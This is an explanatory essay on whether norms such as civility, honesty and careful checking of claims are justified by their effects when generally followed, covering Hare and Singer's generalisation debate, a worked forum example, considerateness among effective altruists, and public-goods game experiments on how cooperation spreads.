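# Justifying civility, careful thinking and similar norms by their effects when they are general

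## What does it mean to say that a norm is good if everyone follows it?

Many everyday rules of conduct, such as courtesy towards strangers, honesty in small matters and care with evidence, do little visible good in any single case but a great deal when a whole community follows them. A town is a better place to live when its people keep their word and check what they repeat, although one broken promise or unchecked rumour hardly makes a difference. Moral philosophers since the eighteenth century have asked whether the benefit of everyone following such a rule gives any one person a reason to follow it, especially when doing so requires some sacrifice and a lapse would hurt nobody.

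In *Considerateness*, Ullmann-Margalit (2011) gave the example of a stranger who enters a shop and holds the door so that it does not slam on the person behind. This takes a second or two, and the benefit is also small. Checking a claim is similar. Someone about to post from memory on a discussion forum that a certain drug halves the risk of stroke could spend ten minutes looking for the trial. The memory is probably right. If it is wrong, some readers will believe something false for a while, and most will forget it.

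People usually praise courtesy or care with evidence for the good it does a group, but the decision to hold the door or look up the trial belongs to one person. In *What Would Happen If Everybody Acted Like Me?*, the Cambridge philosopher A. C. Ewing asked why anyone should refrain from a useful lie on the ground that general lying would be bad, since "My lying certainly will not make everybody tell lies." He imagined a man who argues that he should not have to pay income tax because his payment does him appreciable harm and the treasury no appreciable good. This may be true, but it is also true of almost every other taxpayer, and if they all acted on it there would be no revenue.

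To say that a norm is good if everyone follows it is to compare a group in which everybody keeps the rule with one in which nobody does. Nothing follows directly about a group in which most people keep it, or about the value of one more person keeping it. Universal and partial observance can even have opposite values. Ewing noticed that complete non-violence would be good if everybody practised it, but bad if some people practised it while would-be murderers did not.

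### Norms, free-riders and two moral theories

A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), norms mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, and people enforce them through social pressure, from disapproving looks to gossip, ostracism and violence. Norms cover theft and promise-breaking as well as how close to stand to someone in conversation.

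Theorists disagree about what creates a norm. Many say it is people's expectations of one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2026), in *What are social norms?*, argue instead that people create a norm by expressing support for it to each other, often without words, much as legislators make a law by voting. On the first view, forum members could have a norm of giving sources just by silently expecting them of one another, while on the second they would need to have expressed support for it, for example by thanking one another for sources. On either view, a newcomer can learn the rule and break it, so we can ask why the newcomer should keep it.

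Civility is showing others respect, especially in disagreement. Careful thinking is believing and asserting in proportion to the evidence, and reporting that evidence fairly, including evidence against one's own side. Cullity, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, distinguishes cases where people give up resources to produce a shared good, as volunteers do for an army, from cases where they hold back to avoid spoiling one, as when they limit pollution. Careful thinking is largely the first kind, since it takes work such as checking claims, and civility is largely the second, since it involves restraint such as withholding insults. *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms* gives a simple example of restraint, a shared water supply. A little rubbish from one person does no harm, so each has an incentive to tip rubbish in, but if they all do, the water is ruined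 for everybody.

Free-riding is enjoying a benefit that others produce through restraint or effort without doing one's share. On Cullity's account, people are tempted to free-ride when what each person receives depends mainly on what the others contribute, contributing is likely to leave the contributor worse off, and one person's decision has little effect on how much the others give. If every household already pollutes the water, nobody is free-riding, because there is no restraint to benefit from, though each household has the same incentives as one that pollutes while the others refrain.

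Whether a free-rider does wrong depends partly on what makes an act wrong. Act consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no alternative would have better consequences. In its usual form it gives everyone's interests equal weight, so it may require large sacrifices for strangers. But it does not obviously require a sacrifice that helps no one.

Deontologists hold that some duties bind a person even when breaking them would do more good. They may consider the collective benefits of civility irrelevant, because an insult wrongs its target whatever happens to public debate. This argument is more convincing for insults and lies than for a wrong figure posted in good faith, where it is harder to say who has been wronged. Justifying a norm by what happens when everyone follows it is most useful to people who think consequences matter a great deal but find that the consequences of single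 acts justify too little.

### Universalisability and the generalisation argument

The question "What if everyone did that?" is different from the demand for consistency that philosophers call universalizability, though the two can sound alike. R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, brought that word into ethics in the 1950s. Universalizability requires that what is right for one person be right for anyone in a relevantly similar situation. Being the one who acts is never in itself a relevant difference.

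Hare's example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, is a chain of debts. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. If B judges that he ought to have A imprisoned, he commits himself to a principle about creditors and debtors under which C ought to have B imprisoned. Since B is unlikely to accept that, he will find it hard to keep his judgment about A.

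The American philosopher Marcus Singer used the name "generalisation argument" for the inference that no one ought to do an act because it would be bad if everyone did it. The terms were confusing from the start, because Singer also used "the generalization principle" for much the same thing as Hare's universalisability, and the two men disagreed over the words. Hare insisted that a rule can be universal without being very general. "Always give true evidence on oath" applies to everybody, as "Always tell the truth" does, but it covers far fewer occasions. Greene and Levinstein review this history in *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* and recommend keeping "universalizability" for Hare's requirement and "generalization" for Singer's argument, which seems to be how most philosophers now use the terms.

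One of their examples shows why the difference matters. Molly wants Stephen to win an election because she thinks he would do more for people's welfare than his rival. She also knows that her vote will almost certainly not decide the result, and that getting to the polls is a nuisance. Suppose she stays at home and agrees that any other supporter in her position may do the same. Under Hare's requirement, nobody has grounds to complain, because she claims no special exemption for herself. Under Singer's argument they do, because Stephen would lose if all his supporters stayed at home.

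Act consequentialists can easily accept universalisability. If two acts have equally good consequences and equally good alternatives, they must be both right or both wrong, whoever does them. But Greene and Levinstein point out that under standard act consequentialism, whether an act is right does not depend on what would happen if everyone acted alike. If all of Stephen's supporters stayed at home, he would be defeated, but that defeat is not a consequence of Molly's staying at home.

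The generalisation argument is easily confused with universalisability because people who use the argument normally rely on universalisability too. They reason that if an act were right for one person, it would be right for everyone similarly placed, and that it cannot be right for everyone because the result would be disastrous. Universalisability supports the first step, but it does not show that an act is wrong for each person because it would be disastrous if they all did it. Critics of the argument dispute this second step.

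Hare later thought that universalisability required much more. He argued that someone who prescribes for every position, including that of each person affected, must give equal weight to everyone's preferences, which is a form of utilitarianism. Even if he was right, a free-rider whose lapse hurts nobody can give those preferences equal weight and still free-ride.

### A forum of one hundred members

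A numerical example helps show when the individual and collective reasons diverge. Suppose a forum has 100 members, each about to post one factual claim, and checking a claim takes the poster 10 minutes.

In the steady version of the example, every check does its own small amount of good by saving each of the 99 readers 12 seconds of doubt or confusion, a total of 1,188 seconds, or 19.8 minutes. A check takes one person 10 minutes, so it saves more time than it takes whenever there are more than 50 readers. If all 100 members check, each spends 10 minutes, gains 19.8 from the others' checks, and ends up 9.8 minutes better off than if nobody had checked.

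Anyone who counts everyone's time equally therefore has reason to check in the steady version, whatever the other members do. Only a selfish poster has reason not to, because checking saves the poster no time. Game theorists call this structure a many-person Prisoner's Dilemma. Each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet everyone does worse if nobody cooperates than if everybody does. This is a serious practical problem, but an act consequentialist has no doubt that the poster ought to check, and asking "What if everyone did that?" adds nothing to the case for checking.

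In the threshold version, a check still takes 10 minutes, but a single lapse doesn't harm readers because the forum remains reliable overall. But if more than 20 of the 100 members are careless, people stop believing what they read on the forum and leave, and each member loses 1,000 minutes.

Suppose that five members are careless. A sixth who skips the check saves 10 minutes and harms no one. For an act consequentialist, checking is therefore wrong, because skipping has better consequences. Every other member can reason in the same way. If all 100 do, they save 1,000 minutes in total and lose 100,000. Real forums do not display a running count of careless members. Such a count would prevent this loss, because the twenty-first member would see the danger and stop.

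A lapse affects the forum's survival only when exactly 20 other members are careless, and the group then loses 100,000 minutes. Somebody who counts everyone's time equally should therefore check if the chance of this is greater than 1 in 10,000. For a selfish member, who cares only about losing 1,000 minutes of their own time, the threshold is 1 in 100. On a forum close to collapse, then, the ordinary consequences of a single act give members a strong reason to check. The puzzle arises mainly on a healthy forum, where a member can be nearly certain that one more lapse will change nothing.

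Ewing similarly thought that it is proper to ask what would happen if everybody did the same only when one person's contribution makes no appreciable difference, or too small a difference to outweigh the hardship of making it. When the difference is larger, the act's own effects already justify it.

Another awkward feature of the threshold version is that the group does best when exactly 20 members are careless, since the forum survives and its members save 200 minutes in total. Universal checking is far better than no checking but slightly worse than checking by 80. A defender of the norm has to explain why all 100 should check when 80 would be enough, or else which 20 may skip it.

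Actual norms probably combine the two kinds of effect. An insult hurts its target at once, as in the steady version, and may also weaken people's general willingness to argue in good faith, which could last a long time and then collapse. The more a norm's value lies in preventing this cumulative effect, the less the harm of a single breach can explain why the breach is wrong.

### Three routes from the group to the individual

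People who believe that the healthy forum's members should check anyway have tried to justify this in three ways.

One response is to deny that the lapse is harmless, because conduct influences other people. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt (2017), in *Considering Considerateness*, argue that a considerate act normally has small positive direct effects, but that its indirect effects (those that come through reputation, expectations, imitation and norms) can be large, because it improves a person's reputation and strengthens a culture of cooperation. If other members see a careless post and grow careless themselves, the sixth lapse may lead to a seventh and an eighth. Someone who argues like this can remain an act consequentialist, and in effect rejects Cullity's condition that one person's decision has little effect on what the others contribute. The argument's strength depends on how far conduct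 spreads. It is weakest when nobody sees the lapse, and Ewing dismissed the appeal to bad example partly because secrecy would avoid most of the harm.

Another answer is that the lapse is wrong because it fails a test of generality, whatever its own effects. Singer's generalisation argument is one such test. Rule consequentialism is another, and holds that an act is right if it is allowed by the code whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. The philosopher Brad Hooker has developed its most influential version. A secret lapse fails such a test just as a public one does. But it is hard to explain why a choice should depend on the results of a situation that everyone knows will not come about.

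One member's choice may also be linked to the choices of similar people. Greene and Levinstein compare two people who reason alike to two computers running the same program. Neither computer's output causes the other's, but if the program had a different output, both would show it. By analogy, a member who concludes that a check is not worth the trouble should treat that as the conclusion of everyone who reasons the same way, and count the combined results of their lapses. Secrecy weakens the argument from influence but not this one. Unlike a test of generality, this argument covers only people who do reason alike, so its strength depends on how many of them there are.

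The three justifications give different verdicts when a member of the healthy forum skips a check, no one will ever trace the lapse, and no one else there reasons about such things the way this member does. The lapse influences no one, and no other member's choice is correlated with it. Only someone who applies a test of generality can still call it wrong, and that person cannot point to anybody the lapse has made worse off.

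## How can one person's conduct change what others do?

Suppose a forum member posts from memory that a drug halves the risk of stroke, and another member looks up the trial and replies that the reduction was only 10 per cent. The mistake no longer misleads anyone, but readers may be slower to believe that person's next post. Some will wonder how many other figures on the forum come from memory. A few may notice that skipping the check saved ten minutes and led only to a mild correction, and do the same. If nobody seems to mind, newcomers may conclude that members don't expect one another to check. One post can therefore change its author's reputation, what readers expect of people in general, what they imitate and what they take the norm to be.

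Jeremy Bentham described a similar process in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), using the example of a highway robbery. He argued that one robbery can help to produce another by suggesting the idea to someone already tempted and by weakening the fears that hold them back. Each robber who escapes punishment makes punishment seem less certain. Each also shows that they feel no indignation at robbery and have little fear of other people's indignation, which weakens the force of shame. Bentham thought that people rob without shame where robbery is common and unpunished.

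Bentham distinguished the alarm people feel on hearing of a robbery from the danger, meaning the real increase in their chance of being robbed. Alarm depends on victims whom people can see or picture, so a robbery causes alarm and an unpaid tax does not, although Bentham was certain that general non-payment would ruin a country. Careless claims are more like unpaid taxes. Readers seldom find out that a wrong figure has misled them, so carelessness can spread a long way before it alarms anyone.

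Collins, in *Climate Obligations and Social Norms*, adopts the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that people follow a norm because they believe that most of their group follow it and that most of the group think they ought to. Seeing someone make a claim without checking it weakens the belief that most members check. Whether it also weakens the belief that most members think people ought to check depends on how others react, and a polite request for the source may be enough to preserve that belief. Collins notes that people often enforce norms with no more than a slight frown or a pause, usually without thinking about it.

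People's impressions of a norm rarely match how others actually behave, so a few conspicuous acts can strongly affect those impressions. According to *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change* (2016), influence over perceived norms depends on the source and on the observer's relationship to it, so a moderator's lapse probably does more damage than a stranger's.

### Why belonging to a community matters

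*Considering Considerateness*, by Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt, makes the fullest case for taking these effects seriously. It was written for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible and may therefore be tempted to neglect ordinary decency. For example, a fundraiser might bring in more money by mentioning only the evidence that favours a charity. Someone working on global poverty might think friendliness a poor use of attention, since its direct effect is little more than cheering somebody up for a moment.

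On their definition, a considerate person is noticeably guided, in dealing and communicating with people, by how those people want to be treated. This covers more than civility, and their examples include intellectual honesty, modesty, reliability and following rules. When someone's wishes conflict, they suggest going by what the person would want on reflection. For example, few people enjoy hearing criticism of their career plans, but many would be glad of it later.

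Considerateness can build trust. People who see someone take others' wishes into account have reason to expect the same in future from that person and, to a lesser extent, from the rest of the group. Confidence in the person is a large part of a good reputation, and confidence in the group is a large part of social capital, the trust and shared habits that let a group cooperate. Groups without social capital have to spend money on locks and alarms, and they avoid agreements that they cannot easily verify. If the members of a forum trust one another, one poster can spend ten minutes checking a figure for all 99 readers. Without that trust, the readers would each have to check it themselves, which would take 990 minutes in total.

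Schubert and colleagues point out that a community member's conduct has four indirect effects, because it affects both reputation and social capital, inside the community and outside it.

| | Reputation | Social capital |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the community** | The member's own standing with other members | Trust and cooperation among members |
| **In wider society** | The community's standing with outsiders | Trust and cooperation in society at large |

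80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to effective altruists, says in its guide *Doing good together* that a purely selfish member of the community would care only about the effect on their own standing. The other three effects fall mostly on other people, but anyone who shares the community's aims has reason to count all four.

Belonging to a community makes each effect larger. Somebody who behaves badly in a big city can find new people to deal with, but a bad reputation in a small professional circle is hard to escape. Damaging trust within a community also damages its work, and in a growing community the early members' habits shape those of later members. Outsiders judge the whole group by the members they meet, and a good reputation, which helps the group recruit and find allies, is easier to lose than to rebuild. Vinding (2020), in *Why altruists should be cooperative*, likewise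 argues that people are reluctant to join movements that seem hostile, because they care what membership implies about them. The effect on wider society is the least certain of the four, but Schubert and colleagues think it may be sizeable when a well-known and well-liked group sets a visible example, such as by admitting uncertainty.

In the interview *Stefan Schubert on why it's a bad idea to break the rules* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Wiblin suggested that the harm of a lapse also grows with the size of the community. If one member of a movement exaggerates to win a donation, the deception reduces trust in ten people when the movement has ten members and in 100 people when it has 100, but the donation is no larger.

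This assumes that outsiders' trust in each member falls as far in a larger group as in a smaller one. But one liar among 100 is weaker evidence about the other members than one liar among ten. 80,000 Hours concludes that the two effects of size roughly cancel out, except when bad news spreads widely, because a memorable scandal damages a group of almost any size. In 2017 it judged that a scandal was perhaps the most likely way for effective altruism to suffer a major setback. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and a court later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been one of the movement's leading donors.

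### More than common sense requires

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people trying to do good should probably be much more considerate than common-sense morality asks. Many consequentialist theories already require people to take any good opportunity to help others at fairly small sacrifice to themselves, for instance by giving away a substantial part of their income. Being considerate is another such opportunity if it has large indirect benefits. Schubert and colleagues suggest that effective altruists should state the important arguments against their own views as well as avoid saying false things. They also suggest that effective altruists give one another advice even when doing so brings little reward, and avoid showing off.

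Schubert and colleagues add that consequentialism and common sense start from such different premises that it would be surprising if they required exactly the same amount of considerateness. This is a good reason to expect a difference, but it doesn't show which requires more. That depends on how large the indirect effects are, which nobody in this debate has measured. Schubert and colleagues call their own conclusions tentative.

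*The extraordinary value of ordinary norms* applies the same idea to four norms that people tend to underrate. One is intellectual humility, which is useful because people often overrate their abilities. In surveys, 93 per cent of the American drivers sampled and 69 per cent of the Swedish drivers rated themselves more skilful than their country's median driver. People who often admit to doubt may also be more convincing when they say they are sure. Another norm is to discuss disagreements collaboratively, for example by looking for a further question whose answer would change either side's mind. The argument is that people find flaws in other people's reasoning more easily than in their own, and that quarrels can split a movement, as they split the campaigners for women's votes in Britain.

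On this account, honesty rules out true statements that mislead. When Bill Clinton said of Monica Lewinsky that "there is not a sexual relationship", he was relying on the present tense. The main example of the harm dishonesty does concerns GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Its two founders promoted it on blogs and in email forums while hiding their connection with it. After others found out, GiveWell published an apology, told its existing donors and kept a record of the episode on its website. The remaining norm, helping people, does much of its good directly. An assistant who saves a researcher an hour makes another hour of research possible, whether or not anyone imitates the assistant.

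One commenter objected that the GiveWell founders had broken the ordinary rule against deception, so the case is no evidence for extraordinary honesty. This seems right. The commenter also argued that common-sense morality already accounts for the value of a good reputation. On this view, politicians, businesses and social movements have competed for reputation throughout history, and some of them would have discovered it if exceptional niceness worked better. This second objection is fairly strong for benefits to the person or group that behaves well, but much weaker for benefits to everybody else, since competition gives no one a reason to supply those.

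### The arithmetic of a chain

The size of the indirect effects depends partly on r, the average number of further acts that each act prompts. One considerate act prompts r others, those prompt r², and so on, so the total, including the original, is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is less than 1. The total is 1.25 acts if r is 0.2, 2 if r is 0.5, and 10 if r is 0.9. When r is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, and the conduct spreads until there is no one left to adopt it.

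The chain multiplies the time spent on checks as well as the time they save. In the steady version of the forum example, a check takes the poster 10 minutes and saves the readers 19.8 minutes, a net gain of 9.8 minutes. If r is 0.5, the chain doubles that gain to 19.6 minutes. But on a forum of 40 members, a check would save the 39 readers only 7.8 minutes, and the same chain would double the net loss from 2.2 minutes to 4.4. Prompting more acts of the same kind therefore increases whatever net gain or loss the first act produces. It can justify an act that is not worthwhile by itself only if the later acts do more good than the first.

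This can happen in the threshold version, where a few lapses are harmless but more than 20 careless members destroy the forum. Suppose again that five members are careless and a sixth skips a check. If r is 0.5, the average chain is two lapses long, which would make seven careless members, well below the threshold. But chains vary in length, and the forum collapses if this one reaches 16. If each lapse prompts others independently and at random (following a Poisson distribution), the chance of that is about 1 in 400. The chain saves its members 20 minutes on average, but the expected loss to the group is about 240 minutes. If r is only 0.2, the chance of collapse is about 1 in 8 million and the expected loss is less than a second. For an act consequentialist, the lapse is therefore wrong if r is 0.5 and right if r is 0.2, but no member is likely to know r.

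Even when r is high, influence may seem the wrong explanation of why the act is wrong. Skjerve and Lavik (2019) argue in *Don't Join the Joyride* that we want people to pollute less because global warming does harm, not because someone who drives a wasteful car for fun is a bad role model. Influence does add a reason against the act, but a bad example matters only because the acts that follow it do harm or bring a group closer to harm.

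### What keeps r small

An act can influence people only if they notice it. On a forum with 99 readers, r reaches 0.5 if each reader has about a 1 in 200 chance of changing one post because of what they saw. But readers can't imitate a poster's checking of a figure unless the poster gives a source, because a correct figure looks the same whether it was checked or remembered. Collins similarly observes that quietly giving up one flight does nothing for a norm against flying if no one sees it. Announcing it may not help either, if other people think it is showing off and punish it.

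Further acts also count towards r only if they would not have happened anyway. Sometimes a good act causes other people to do less. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an institute that needs another $100,000. If one donor does not give, others will probably fill the gap in time, so a donation partly replaces theirs. On a forum, a member who corrects everybody's mistakes may lead others to stop checking. In such cases r is negative, and if it is −0.5, each act raises the total by only two-thirds of an act. The effort that others save is not necessarily wasted, since the other donors, for example, can support something else.

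The effect of an example also depends on how many people already follow the norm. If 95 of the forum's 100 members already check their claims, a good example can win over only the other five, but a bad one can influence any of the 95. In a healthy group, a person can therefore probably do more harm by lapsing than good by setting an example. The reverse is true where almost everyone is careless. *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms* also claims that newcomers adapt to the level of honesty they find, so that communities become either mostly honest or mostly dishonest. For that to happen, r would have to be above 1 for at least part of that process, and the reader who commented on the GiveWell case doubted that communities really divide like this.

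Kindness can also spread through the people who receive it. *The Social Contagion of Generosity* begins with a drive-through restaurant in Winnipeg where, one morning in 2012, a stranger paid for the next customer's coffee, that customer paid for the next, and 226 more did the same. Newspapers report chains like this because they are so long, so they are poor evidence of how long a typical chain lasts. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity* that, in theory, such chains do not sustain themselves. A small courtesy such as holding a door may also be too small to start one.

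### Secret acts, bad norms and the costs of being considerate

The causal argument depends on who is watching, so it is strong for a well-known member of a small group and weak for a traveller among strangers. Ewing argued that secrecy avoids most of the harm. One reply is that a secret lapse still influences the person who commits it. Bentham thought that getting drunk once makes a person more disposed to do it again, even if the first occasion does no harm, and Schubert and colleagues say that being considerate when it hardly matters helps to form the habit for when it does. But this reply works only if the habit carries over from secret acts to public ones, and plenty of people seem able to be polite to their colleagues and rude to strangers.

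A further difficulty is that reputation depends on what people believe, so a member who discovers a colleague's fraud and thinks only of the community's good name may have a reason to hide it. A footnote by Schubert and colleagues suggests an answer. They say that if consequentialism really does have bad effects in practice, consequentialists should want it to have a bad reputation. On this view, trust is valuable when people have good grounds for it, and concealment cannot produce that kind of trust, however well it protects the community's name.

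The same process also supports bad norms. If members of a forum admire clever insults, insulting an opponent improves the author's standing, encourages imitation and strengthens the norm. People pass on bad treatment as well as good, according to *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity*. The spread of conduct is therefore a reason to keep good norms and, where one has enough influence, to resist bad ones, but it is not in itself a reason to conform. Deciding which norms are good requires a separate judgment about what happens when people generally follow them. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Schubert recommended that effective altruists work out their own norms on matters central to their purpose, such as standards of evidence. On other matters, he thought it easier to accept society's existing norms. He also regretted that readers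 had taken the original article as a plea for niceness, when he had meant that people should follow norms. He thought that honesty should usually take priority when it conflicts with niceness.

Schubert and colleagues concede that considerateness has several drawbacks. Someone who is very helpful with trivial requests will receive more of them. Sending repeated emails about a neglected problem is an imposition, but there may be no gentler way to get attention for it. Other people's wishes can be unreasonable, as when a worker in an open-plan office demands complete silence, and giving in may encourage further demands. Vinding adds that fear of confrontation and the wish to conform can make people too accommodating. For a few people, the time that considerateness takes is a serious drawback. Schubert's example was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose research he considered too valuable to interrupt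 to write everyone's letters of recommendation.

The value of considerateness also depends on how soon its benefits are needed. Trust and reputation take time to build, so they matter less to someone who thinks the next few years are decisive than to someone who expects most of a community's good work to come decades later. A person's own reputation may become useful fairly quickly, but trust in society at large takes much longer to build, so a short time horizon reduces its value the most.

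## How far do courtesy, rudeness and dishonesty spread in experiments?

Writers who call kindness or rudeness contagious may mean that people respond to the conduct they see or receive, that the effect spreads to third parties who never met whoever started it, or that it lasts. Experiments give good evidence that people respond, much weaker evidence that the effect spreads to third parties, and little evidence about how long it lasts. Most of the evidence comes from games played for small sums of money. In ordinary life, friends behave alike partly because people choose friends who resemble them. Experimenters can rule out this explanation by deciding at random who meets whom.

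### How many people adjust to what others do

The economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk ran cooperation experiments with more than 100,000 people in 125 countries. The University of Bonn (2026) reported that 69 per cent of participants chose to cooperate and that people systematically underestimated how willing others were to do the same. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with about half as many participants, found that cooperation was widespread but varied systematically between countries.

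According to SAFE (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt, participants were more likely to cooperate if they expected others to. This doesn't prove that expectations change conduct, since cooperative people may assume that others are like them. Better evidence is that people became more willing to cooperate, though only modestly, when they learned that others shared their concern for the common good.

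Researchers usually study such responses with the public-goods game. Typically, four people each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to put into a shared project, and the experimenter pays every member 0.4 tokens for each token in the project. The players end with 20 tokens each if they all keep everything and 32 each if they all give everything. But a player loses 0.6 tokens on each token they give, so a selfish player gives nothing, much as a selfish poster in the steady version of the forum example never checks.

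Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked 44 students in Zurich how much they would give for each average amount, from 0 to 20 tokens, that the other three members of their group might give. Each student's answers had a one in four chance of deciding what that student actually gave, so they had a reason to answer carefully. Half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30 per cent gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Another 14 per cent roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more.

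Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' average contribution exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less. Fischbacher and colleagues thought this could explain why contributions usually fall when people play the game repeatedly. If conditional cooperators give slightly less than the last average, the next average is lower, and they then give slightly less than that. A group can therefore become less cooperative even when most of its members respond to good conduct.

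The main pattern has held up. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and classified 61 per cent of people as conditional cooperators and 19 per cent as free-riders. The proportions may depend on the setting. Allen, Karachiwalla and Rakshit (2025), in *Are poor people conditionally cooperative?*, asked people in rural Mozambique how much they would contribute to a new public programme depending on how many of their neighbours did, and reported results that differed from those of earlier studies. Baader, Gächter and colleagues found that people were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would gain them less or hurt the other player more, and concluded that conditional cooperation is not a fixed trait.

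People may also give more when they can make their gift depend on other people's. *Boosting prosocial behavior through conditional giving* reports an experiment with 15,600 people in 42 countries. Some participants could make a donation to charity conditional on the share of donors in their country, and this option increased giving. This is evidence that people care whether others do their part, although choosing a condition in advance is different from reacting to someone's example.

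A more serious doubt is whether the players understand the game. For *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, Katuščák and Miklánek (2022) had the same people play several versions. In one, players saw the average contribution of their own group. In another, they saw an average of random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution. People still gave more when the random average was higher. Katuščák and Miklánek attributed about two-thirds of the apparent conditional cooperation to confusion, the influence of whatever number was on the screen, and similar causes. In a separate comparison, the share was 59 per cent, or 45 per cent among participants who clearly understood the instructions.

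Most of the remainder came from a dislike of unequal payoffs. Conformity, or following others regardless of the payoffs, accounted for about a tenth of the total, and returning kindness for kindness accounted for almost none. This makes it harder to use these games as evidence about norms, since conformity is the part that most resembles following a norm. But strangers in a laboratory start without a norm, so the result may understate conformity in a community that already has one.

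### Does the influence reach third parties?

When someone who receives a kindness is then kind to a stranger, only one person has changed their behaviour. The influence reaches the stranger if they also behave differently as a result. Fowler and Christakis (2010) argued in *Cooperative behavior cascades in human social networks* that this happens, and that the influence can travel three steps.

Fowler and Christakis reanalysed public-goods games in which 240 people had played six rounds in groups of four. The groups changed every round and no two people met twice, so nobody could return a favour or gain a reputation. For each extra token that a person gave, each of the other three members gave 0.19 tokens more in the next round, to different partners. Those partners gave 0.07 more in the round after that, although they had never seen the original contribution. In a version where players could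 pay to reduce one another's earnings, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05, and the partners' own next partners gave 0.06 more. Adding up the effects over all the rounds, Fowler and Christakis estimated that one extra token in the first round led other people to give three more.

The estimate at three steps is suspiciously large. Fowler and Christakis explained distant effects as direct effects multiplied together, so if people pass on a quarter of what they receive, 16 extra tokens lead to 4 and then to 1. By that rule, a direct effect of 0.18 should shrink to about 0.03 at two steps and 0.006 at three. The two-step estimate fits this within its margin of error, but the three-step estimate is ten times too large. Several routes could link the same two players, which would raise the expected figure, but hardly tenfold. Perhaps everyone in a session was drifting in the same direction for other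 reasons.

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, tested the claim by planting players in online games. Each game had 24 players, who each played ten rounds with the same five neighbours. A player's decisions affected only those neighbours, who had other neighbours in turn. Twenty of the players were people recruited online, and the other four were controlled by a computer, which gave either everything or nothing in every round. People next to a generous planted player gave more, and people next to a selfish one gave less.

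In 20 further games, Suri and Watts put the generous planted players together in pairs, so that some people had two of them as neighbours and others were two steps away. Those two steps away gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in games without planted players. Having two generous neighbours raised contributions less than having one did, apparently because some people took the chance to free-ride. Suri and Watts added that distance meant something different in the earlier study, where groups changed every round and an effect at several steps partly reflected people continuing to act as they had before.

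A simpler design shows the second step more clearly. Liu, Safin and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network*, arranged 125 students in short chains. The first student in each chain played one round with a computer presented as another player, which gave either 9 of its 10 tokens or only 1. That student then played with someone new. The second student saw what the first one gave, then also played with a new partner. For each extra token the computer gave, the first student gave 0.24 more in the next game. The second gave only 0.04 more, which could easily be chance.

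Liu and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of indirect influence, but their experiment was too small to detect the indirect effect that would be expected. If the direct effect at each link were 0.24, the effect after two links would be only about 0.06, and the generous and selfish chains would have differed by less than half a token at the second student. Contributions typically varied by about three tokens from one student to another, and there were only about 31 second students in each kind of chain. The result is therefore as consistent with indirect influence that fades quickly as with no indirect influence.

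This also makes the studies less contradictory than their conclusions suggest. Effects of 0.07 and 0.04 at two steps are similar, and both are small. The experiments are consistent with a person passing on perhaps a fifth of what they receive, and the next person passing on a fifth of that. They give little support to the idea that a typical act appreciably changes how people three steps away behave.

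Fowler and Christakis cite some evidence from outside the laboratory. In a field experiment, a canvasser at the door urged a resident to vote, and a second person in the household, who had not spoken to the canvasser, also became more likely to vote. But people who live together have many chances to influence each other, and urging someone to act is different from setting an example. Fowler and Christakis left open whether generosity spreads this far in natural networks.

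### How long the effect lasts

In the games that Fowler and Christakis analysed, the influence of a first-round partner did not fade much, though the whole game lasted only six rounds. Each extra token from a partner was associated with about 0.15 more from the other player two rounds later and 0.17 more four rounds later. *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* (Bond, 2019) analysed similar games with different rules for punishment. Cooperation spread from person to person under all of them, but further and for more rounds where players could punish others severely at little cost to themselves.

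A forum whose moderators can easily remove careless posts may benefit more from a good example than one without moderators. We cannot tell from six rounds of a game whether an example still has an effect after a month.

### Does bad conduct spread more easily than good?

In the chains that Liu and colleagues studied, students who met the selfish computer gave about 1.6 tokens less in their next game. Those who met the generous one gave about half a token more, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. Contributions often fall after the first round anyway, which could exaggerate the difference, but the second students in the chains, most of whom had met more ordinary partners, showed no clear fall.

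Gray, Ward and Norton (2014) found a similar pattern in an experiment that Liu and colleagues describe. Each participant first received a share of another person's money and then decided how to divide some money with someone new. People who had received nothing gave less than the others, but people who had received the whole sum gave no more than those who had received half. Perhaps people expect an equal split, so receiving more does not change what they think they owe others.

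Being treated well also has a different effect from seeing someone else treated well. In *The Social Contagion of Generosity*, Tsvetkova and Macy (2014) invited people to a game and paid each of them a bonus, which they could give up so that a stranger could also take part. People were more willing to do this if they had been invited through a stranger's generosity, but less willing if they had only seen that generosity was common, perhaps because they thought others would take care of it. This is a problem for the argument from good example, which often relies on onlookers. If 95 members of a forum visibly check their claims, the other five may see less need to check theirs.

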